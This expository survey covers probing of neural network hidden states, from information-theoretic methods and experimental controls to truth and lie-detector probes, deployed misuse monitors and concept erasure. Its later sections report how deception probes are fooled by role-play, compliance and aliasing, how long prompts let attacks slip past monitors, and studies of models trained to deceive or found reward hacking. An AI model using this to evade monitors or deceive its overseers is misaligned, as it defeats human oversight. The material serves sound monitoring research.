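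Their own experiment shows that real probes are not perfect. They trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from either multilingual BERT or fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. But BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. BERT's vector determines which word it belongs to, and therefore that word's fastText vector, so it must contain at least as much information about the part of speech. The probes had too little data to learn to extract it.

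Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution to the control task is a lookup table. They see no reason to penalise probes for memorising, since knowing words is part of knowing a language.

The proof by Pimentel and colleagues shows that "encodes" cannot simply mean "contains information about". Most researchers who use linear probes want to know whether the information is in a form that later layers could easily use. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a sensible question and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, which two papers from the same year offer.

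### Measuring the effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov measure both how well a probe predicts labels and how much effort it takes to reach that performance. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. That is one bit when p is 50% and about 0.014 bits when p is 99%. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

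The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random seed and the training procedure. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels with no help from a probe, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each for 45 tags. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with blocks that roughly double in size. The total length is

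L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs few examples soon makes the labels cheap to send. One that has to memorise each word keeps paying for words it has not yet seen.

Voita and Titov repeated the control task on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers:

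| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take 75% more bits to send. The accuracies of layers 1 and 2 are so close that their order depends on the random seed, but their code lengths clearly differ. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results.

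Code length still depends on the kind of probe and how it is trained, although Voita and Titov found the same pattern across ten probe settings.

### Limiting the reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class V of permitted readers, for example all linear readouts. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that any reader in V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest loss without seeing X. The usable information is

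I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information equals R² times the variance of Y, so the R² of a linear probe for dates or places measures it.

Processing can create usable information. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but a reader who can't break the cipher gets almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Similarly, in the size and colour example, the hidden state (s, c) contains one bit about whether size and colour match, but a linear reader can't use any of it. If the next layer adds the product s·c as a third coordinate, a linear reader can get the whole bit, even though the total information hasn't changed.

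This answers the argument from information theory. A linear probe can measure what a network contributes, as long as the claim is that a linear model can use the concept. Linear models only roughly approximate the network's later layers.

*Conditional probing* (2021) extends the idea to information that a baseline, such as the identity of the word, does not already provide. It trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the hidden state. The difference between their losses measures what the hidden state adds, because a hidden state that only repeats the baseline would not help the second probe.

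### Controls for probing experiments

Researchers now use several controls, which rule out different explanations of a high score:

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A fault in the test, such as overlap between training and test data |
| Randomly initialised network | The architecture and the input are enough, without training |
| Text-only baseline | The words alone give the concept away |
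| Reduced dimension | The probe needs thousands of weights, so it may be memorising |
| Leave-word-out split | The probe has memorised the labels of particular words |

Comparing a probe's accuracy with its score on shuffled labels can exaggerate the network's contribution. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a description expressed with 63.6% accuracy. With shuffled labels, it scored 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A classifier using only word frequencies scored 54.6%, and a probe on the network's initial word vectors scored 54.5%. The later layers therefore added about nine points, far less than the 53-point gap between real and shuffled labels.

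Unlike ordinary shuffled labels, the labels in a control task follow a rule that the probe can learn. Shuffling can serve a similar purpose if it preserves the shortcut that the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another, will succeed. Patches from early in the model's written reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The paper therefore compares the probes with controls whose labels are shuffled only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so position alone does not explain their performance.

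An untrained network can be a strong baseline because its hidden states still contain information about the input words. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, though the online code length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compares BERT's hidden states with random vectors of the same variance, which are easier to beat because they contain no information about the input. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps one property of the trained weights at a time and randomises the rest, which helps identify what training contributed.

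Text-only baselines usually run logistic regression on word counts, with less weight on words that occur in most texts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried to detect unsafe prompts from single words, word pairs, short character sequences and prompt length, and used the best of these, character sequences, as its baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts only a probe's margin over the stronger of two baselines, a text classifier and always guessing the most common class. Within one study, probes can beat the text baseline for some concepts and not others. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for different kinds of reasoning step beat the best text classifier overall in all three models, but the text classifier did slightly better on one measure for steps that break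 a problem into parts, because such steps use stock phrases.

Researchers can reduce a probe's dimension, as Hewitt and Liang did with their 10-dimensional probes. A probe for a yes-or-no concept already uses only one direction, so they can instead shrink the hidden state before probing it, for example by keeping only the directions in which it varies most. This can remove information about a concept that causes little variation.

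A leave-word-out split groups the examples by word, just as the probe for European cities needed them grouped by city. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, describes this control but runs a related one. The data pair moral sentences with immoral ones, such as one about lying to protect a brother and one about lying to humiliate him. A classifier using only word counts could separate the two kinds with 63% accuracy. The probe still worked when it was trained on three kinds of sentence pair and tested on a fourth, which shared almost none of the words that distinguished moral from immoral sentences. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, similarly test probes for concepts such as intention on a type of scenario that was absent from training, so that a shared template can't inflate the score.

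None of these controls rules out a confound that the network encodes, such as a property that correlates with truth in the probe's training statements.

### When a probe finds nothing

A low score can also mislead. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) studies probes for gender, race, religion and age. Researchers often test such probes on pairs of sentences that differ only in a marker such as "man" or "woman", but many sentences in realistic text have no marker.

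Suppose that a fraction α of the texts have a marker, and that the hidden states of the others lie midway between the two groups on average. To get the AUROC, pick one text at random from each group. Both have a marker with probability α², exactly one does with probability 2α(1 − α), and neither does with probability (1 − α)². The best possible AUROC is therefore

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

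where s is the largest d′ that any direction can reach. When only one of the texts has a marker, the distance between their average scores is half as large, and when neither does, the probe can only guess.

If s is large and α is 0.3, this comes to 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. Hai and Li tested six models on all four attributes. The AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 cases when every text had a marker, but fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 with the same models when 30% of 300 texts had one. Under the theory's assumptions, a nonlinear probe couldn't exceed the formula's value either, because the missing information isn't in the text.

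Smaller effects take more test data to distinguish from chance. With s = 1 and α = 0.3, the formula implies that even the best possible probe needs about 300 held-out texts for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Halving α to 0.15 raises this to about 1,200. Trained probes need more. An audit that finds nothing with 100 texts under these conditions is underpowered and provides little evidence that the model is unbiased.

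Careless statistics can also make an effect appear where there is none. Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise and treated five ways of splitting the same data as five independent experiments. They got false positives in 22–37% of cases instead of the intended 5%.

Probe scores near the maximum leave little room to show a difference. Reblitz-Richardson tracked a probe for moral language while the model OLMo-2 1B was training. Accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and barely changed through step 36,000. Adding noise to the hidden states until the probe fails can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy. After further training on three different collections of text, probe accuracy was 74–75% in every case, but the average amount of noise the probes tolerated ranged from 5.63 to 7.38.

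### How much of the hidden state a concept accounts for

Even a reliable score doesn't measure how much of the hidden state a concept accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed the speech model wav2vec2 and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. We can't tell from these scores which of the two accounts for more of the hidden state, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes.

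Their encoding probe reverses the direction of prediction, using ridge regression to predict the hidden state from labelled features, including the speaker, speech sounds, acoustics, words and syntax. The researchers then remove one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained share of the variance increases. Because the other features remain in the regression, the increase measures only what the removed group adds to them.

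Acoustics and speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity in the original model, even though the speaker was easier to decode. The contrast was sharpest in a version trained to identify speakers. Ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from its top layers, but removing the features for speech sounds hardly changed the unexplained variance, while removing those for the speaker's identity left almost all of the variance unexplained.

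The method is also relevant to the concern that probes for grammar only detect words. In BERT, word features contributed more than syntactic ones, but removing the syntactic features still made the predictions worse, so the hidden states vary with syntax in ways that the word features could not explain. Shen and colleagues caution that the results depend on which features they included and how detailed each group was.

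The share of variance also depends on the choice of coordinates, while the best accuracy of a linear probe does not. Suppose a hidden state is (10a, b), where a is the speaker, b is the speech sound, and both are independently +1 or −1. A linear probe can decode either perfectly, but b accounts for only 1/101 of the variance. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 would raise b's share to half. The network could still use b when its share is small, since later layers could give it a large weight.

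## Which concept a probe has learned: the case of truth and deception

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the concept its designers had in mind. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is in Egypt" is false, but the first sentence also names a country that often appears near "Paris" in text, and it is the more probable sentence. A probe could rely on truth, association or probability and get the same score. The controls in the previous section can't show which of these the probe uses.

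Researchers have studied this problem most closely for truth, because a probe that reliably tracked truth could serve as a lie detector for language models.

### Truth, association and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on a language model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann soon objected that these probes failed in basic ways, for example on statements containing "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suspected that such probes had learned a feature that was only correlated with truth in the training data. One candidate they discuss is a close association between the things a statement mentions, such as Beijing and China.

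A small example shows how this can go wrong. Write the hidden state as (t, ka), where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, a is +1 if the city and country are closely associated and −1 if not, and k is how strongly the association shows up relative to truth. In affirmative statements, a = t. The difference of class means is then proportional to (1, k), and the probe's score is

t + k²a = (1 + k²)t,

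which always has the right sign. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false although the association is close, so for negated statements a = −t and the score becomes (1 − k²)t. If k is greater than 1, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If half the training statements are negated, the association no longer differs between the classes on average. The difference of means is then proportional to (1, 0), and the probe reads t alone.

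Marks and Tegmark tried this remedy on Meta's Llama 2 models, training probes on one set of simple statements and testing them on sets with other topics or structures. Adding the opposites of the training statements improved accuracy on the other sets. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

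"The Geometry of Truth" also tested whether the probes were detecting how probable a statement was rather than whether it was true. Truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.85 for the statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations, since "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. Probes trained to distinguish probable from improbable endings of nonfactual text did worse than chance on datasets where this correlation was negative. Probability alone therefore can't explain why the truth probes worked on other datasets.

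In a third test, Marks and Tegmark asked the model to label a statement TRUE or FALSE and added the probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of the statement. On their scale, 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones. For the 13B model, with probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference of means scored 0.85 and logistic regression only 0.33, although the two were similarly accurate as probes. But the difference of means between probable and improbable text scored 0.70, even though it made a poor truth probe. The statements in this test were about Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so the test could not separate the two concepts. None of the experiments could separate truth from what people commonly believe, because all the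 statements were simple and uncontroversial.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation for why a network that learns to predict text would represent truth at all. It describes a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true ones, and false alongside false, so whether the text so far is true helps to predict what comes next. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

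### Searching for truth without labels

Supervised truth probes depend on people to say what is true, and people make mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Answer each question both ways. "Are cats mammals?" gives x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No".
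2. Subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word.
3. Fit a linear probe with an output p between 0 and 1 that minimises

L = (1/n) Σ { [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))² }.

4. For a new question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and check whether the result is above one half.

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 for every statement would meet this condition, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. The loss doesn't determine whether a probability above 0.5 means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

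Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to find correct answers in the hidden states even when the model's written answers were wrong.

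Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so they ran experiments.

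In the first experiment, the researchers gave Chinchilla-70B film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at distinguishing good reviews from bad ones fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. A linear probe can do this only if the hidden state encodes the combination of the answer and the last word, because the first term of the loss requires opposite outputs for the two answers.

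In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In most experiments, taking the direction in which the paired hidden states differ most gave similar results to contrast-consistent search, so the logic of negation contributed little to the results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) gives the same explanation for the failure. Step 2 removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and the method then picks up the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge.

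### Lie detectors under role-play

Later probes aimed to detect lies and deception in a model's own output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such probes in 2025 by contrasting honest and dishonest instructions. Jayabahu (2026) reports in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that they reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.999 on held-out cases of strategic deception. But von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that the training statements were all true scientific facts, and only the instruction before them differed. The training labels therefore fit "someone told the model to be dishonest" at least as well as "the model is lying".

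Von Klinski and colleagues tested lie detectors on role-play. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and two of Google's Gemma models 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once with the model as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The system prompt described the character but did not tell the model what to answer. This produced 8,916 responses, one true and one false for each question and model. The researchers count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently answers, even if it fits the character. A probe that follows the character's beliefs won't flag the falsehoods that reach the user, though it isn't necessarily broken.

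In these data, the system prompt alone gives away whether the answer is true. In a second version, the researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three datasets in which truth runs against a possible confound:

- For likelihood, the model first sees a series of questions in which wrong answers earn points, which makes the wrong answer to the next question more probable than the right one.
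- For persona belief, the prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves open whether the reply should agree.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong one is "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for eight earlier probes, an adapted version of one of them, and the researchers' new probe. One of the eight, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), reads the hidden state while the model answers that question about its previous reply. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

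| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts and their negations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions, main direction of difference | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
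| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: facts in chat format plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

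Every earlier probe did worse than chance on at least one of the three confounder datasets, and all but one did so on the compliance dataset. Those probes ranked a wrong answer in the requested brackets above a correct answer in other brackets. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train assistants to be honest, so a dishonest answer is usually also a disobedient one.

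Several probes scored much lower with the shared prompt. Cooney's probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The same probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant's prompt, so the drop wasn't simply due to the researchers inserting an answer the model would not have given.

The new probe is trained on the facts in chat format, plus questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the right answer is yes. The training data include both answers, labeled only by whether they are correct. Because the wrong answer follows the instruction and has a probability above 99%, the probe can't use compliance or likelihood as a proxy for truth. Its perfect scores on the confounder datasets are therefore not very surprising. Its scores of 0.980 and 0.976 on the personas are better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. However, much of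 the gain over the first row came from reading the hidden state at the end-of-turn marker instead of at the statement's last word, which by itself raised the first-row probe's score from 0.628 to 0.900.

The results on the Gemma models are more mixed. The new probe's average never fell below 0.900, but on Gemma 3 with a shared prompt, the probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt did better (0.934 against 0.900). On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder datasets but only 0.171 with a shared prompt, so there is probably at least one more confound that nobody has identified.

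Cooney's own tests also show that the performance of lie detectors depends heavily on the kind of lie. When a prompt induced the lies, four detectors performed better on more capable models, across 31 models. But on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse. Only a language model that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

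### Labels that fit two concepts equally well

Von Klinski and colleagues could separate truth from compliance because they had examples in which the two differ. Without such examples, more data doesn't show which concept a probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

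With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same. A researcher who trains one probe for "truth" and another for "prescribed answer" on ally rounds is giving both the same labels and will get the same probe twice. With a rival the two labels are opposites, so for this probe

AUROC for truth = 1 − AUROC for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for deceiving rivals until it did so in every test round. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally rounds had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival rounds. A probe trained on both kinds of round scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

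The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may have read a leftover copy of it. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. When the model was instructed to deceive, the probe's score stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. This suggests the probe can also read a bit the model has computed.

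Ordinary validation can't reveal aliasing. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one wording, a newly fitted probe and one fitted on a reference wording both classified every held-out ally round correctly. On the same rival rounds, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986. Someone who refits a probe for every prompt or checkpoint could mistake a difference like this for a change in the network.

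### When the inputs get longer

A probe can also fail because its inputs change in a way unrelated to the concept. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. All the training prompts were short, but Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 14% of these requests in short prompts and 99% in long ones. An attention probe missed 10% and 88%, respectively.

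Averaging explains the first failure. Suppose a request has 100 harmful tokens that score +5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 300 tokens, the average is +1, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1.

Using the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but in a long prompt some harmless token is likely to score high by chance. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The Google DeepMind team selected a probe that takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks in multi-turn conversations,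 about twice as many as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed.

### Error rates and costs of deployed monitors

Despite these failures, probes are attractive as monitors because they use hidden states the network already computes. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the two methods spot conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes were trained on Llama 3.3 70B's hidden states for synthetic text, but reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on test sets of mostly real text. They performed about as well as a medium-sized language model, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

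However, AUROC can overstate how well a monitor works. With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones in 10,000 conversations. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter, with a language model checking the uncertain cases.

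Kramár and colleagues also found it useful to have a probe pass some prompts to a language model. Their selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model and had a weighted error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing about 8% of prompts from the probe to Flash gave a lower error than either had alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

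*Models know when they're reward hacking* (autumn 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies probes to AI agents that satisfy a task's scoring through a shortcut, such as copying a remembered solution. Goodfire found this behaviour in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. Its researchers computed a direction as the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples, then looked for internet text that scored high along it. They found passages about manufacturers tuning processors for speed tests and about an image network that cheated by hiding information. These passages have little in common with the code except the idea of gaming a measure, so the direction is less likely to reflect a confound in the wording. The probes also detected cases that language models had missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

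The second report, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), gives the most detailed figures on computing overhead. It describes a probe for a model with 501 billion parameters. The probe is a nonlinear recurrent network of about 350,000 parameters that updates its state at every token. The researchers split agents' working sessions into passages and set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless validation sessions would trigger an alarm. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the system's output by 0.6% when it had its own graphics processor and by 4.8% when it shared one.

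The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on over a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model with a single attempt at each passage. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. They also wrongly flagged at most 0.09% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, while the probe wrongly flagged 0.56%.

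### Building the training data

The experiments on truth favour training examples that set the intended concept against its likely confounds. The example with cities and countries shows how many may be necessary. Let q be the share of training statements in which association and truth agree. The difference of means is then proportional to (1, k(2q − 1)), and the score of a statement in which they disagree is

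(1 − k²(2q − 1))t.

With k = 2, this has the right sign only if q is below 62.5%. A probe trained on a set with 10% counterexamples would still get every counterexample wrong. Logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant need fewer counterexamples here because they give less weight to a property that varies within each class.

Counterexamples can be hard to get. Jayabahu points out that a monitor for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving may have no labelled deception to train on. The forced wrong answers of von Klinski and colleagues are an easy substitute, since anyone can write them without waiting for a model to lie. These answers improved detection under role-play, but the study did not include models with hidden beliefs like the ones on which Cooney's detectors did badly.

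Researchers can only write counterexamples for confounds they have thought of. McKenzie and colleagues used a classifier based on word counts to find and remove examples whose labels could be guessed from words like "minor" or "trivial". Their probe still flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped doing so when they deleted "emergency". Labelled data from the intended setting helped more broadly. Adding 32 examples from the evaluation datasets clearly improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model.

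The labels also limit what a probe can learn. In both the high-stakes and the cyber-misuse study, a language model supplied the labels, so the probes may reproduce how that model classifies danger. Alfano and colleagues found that training with a label for each passage, rather than a single label for the whole session, made the probe better at locating the harm but worse at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones.

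## Removing a concept to test whether the network uses it

Even a probe that has learned exactly the intended concept can't show that the network uses it. One way to find out is to remove the concept from the hidden states.

### Information that a network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. A probe then predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy from the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% from the comparison network, against 50% for guessing.

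Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy was only about 63%, but it was again almost the same for both networks. In a toy task, networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. The probes in these experiments had a hidden layer, so the results are not limited to linearly decodable information.

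Decodable information is not always idle. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which networks' predictions tended to follow properties that probes could extract easily, as measured by code length. To find out whether a network uses a particular concept, researchers can run a removal test:

1. Edit the hidden states so that a linear probe can no longer read the concept.
2. Run the rest of the network on the edited states and measure how much worse its output gets.
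3. Repeat this with an equally large random edit, since almost any edit does some damage.

If removing the concept does clearly more damage than the random edit, the network was using something that the edit removed.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a popular way to do the first step. For a concept that is either present or absent, it works as follows:

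1. Train a linear probe with weights w.
2. Remove the component along w from every hidden state: h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w. The probe now gives the same output for every input.
3. Train a new probe on the edited states and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

The nullspace of a probe with weight vector w is the set of hidden states h for which w·h = 0. Step 2 moves each hidden state to the nearest point in this set. If a concept has k classes, the probe has one weight vector per class, so each round removes up to k directions.

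The earlier example of a probe that cancels noise shows why one round of removal may not be enough. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both coordinates have variance 1 within each class, and their covariance is 0.8. The best probe is w = (1, −0.8), with an AUROC of 0.99. Projecting it out leaves every hidden state on the line through (0.8, 1), perpendicular to w. Along this line, the classes' average scores are 0.8 · 2 = 1.6 apart, and the variance within each class is 0.64 + 1 + 2 · 0.8 · 0.8 = 2.92. This gives d′ = 1.6/√2.92 = 0.94, so a new probe still reaches an AUROC of Φ(0.66) = 0.75.

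A second round would remove this line too, leaving nothing of the hidden state. This happens because w is a filter and doesn't point in the direction in which the classes differ. Projecting out the difference of means, (2, 0), would have removed all the linear information about the class in one step and kept the second coordinate.

Erasing a concept from a real network can take many rounds. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried to erase information about correctness from five language models, and after 32 rounds new probes still had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.75.

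### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used nullspace projection to find which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased a property from the last layer's hidden states, then had BERT's output layer predict the words. BERT's accuracy was 94% before any edit because the input included the words it had to predict.

They used two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the erased property back, by attaching a vector for the correct label to each edited hidden state and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, the edit must have removed something else too. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

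| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
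| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much damage removing a property caused. The correlation was close to zero, though six properties are too few to say much about a correlation, and the probing tasks differ in difficulty. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a probe could find them easily but removing them did no harm.

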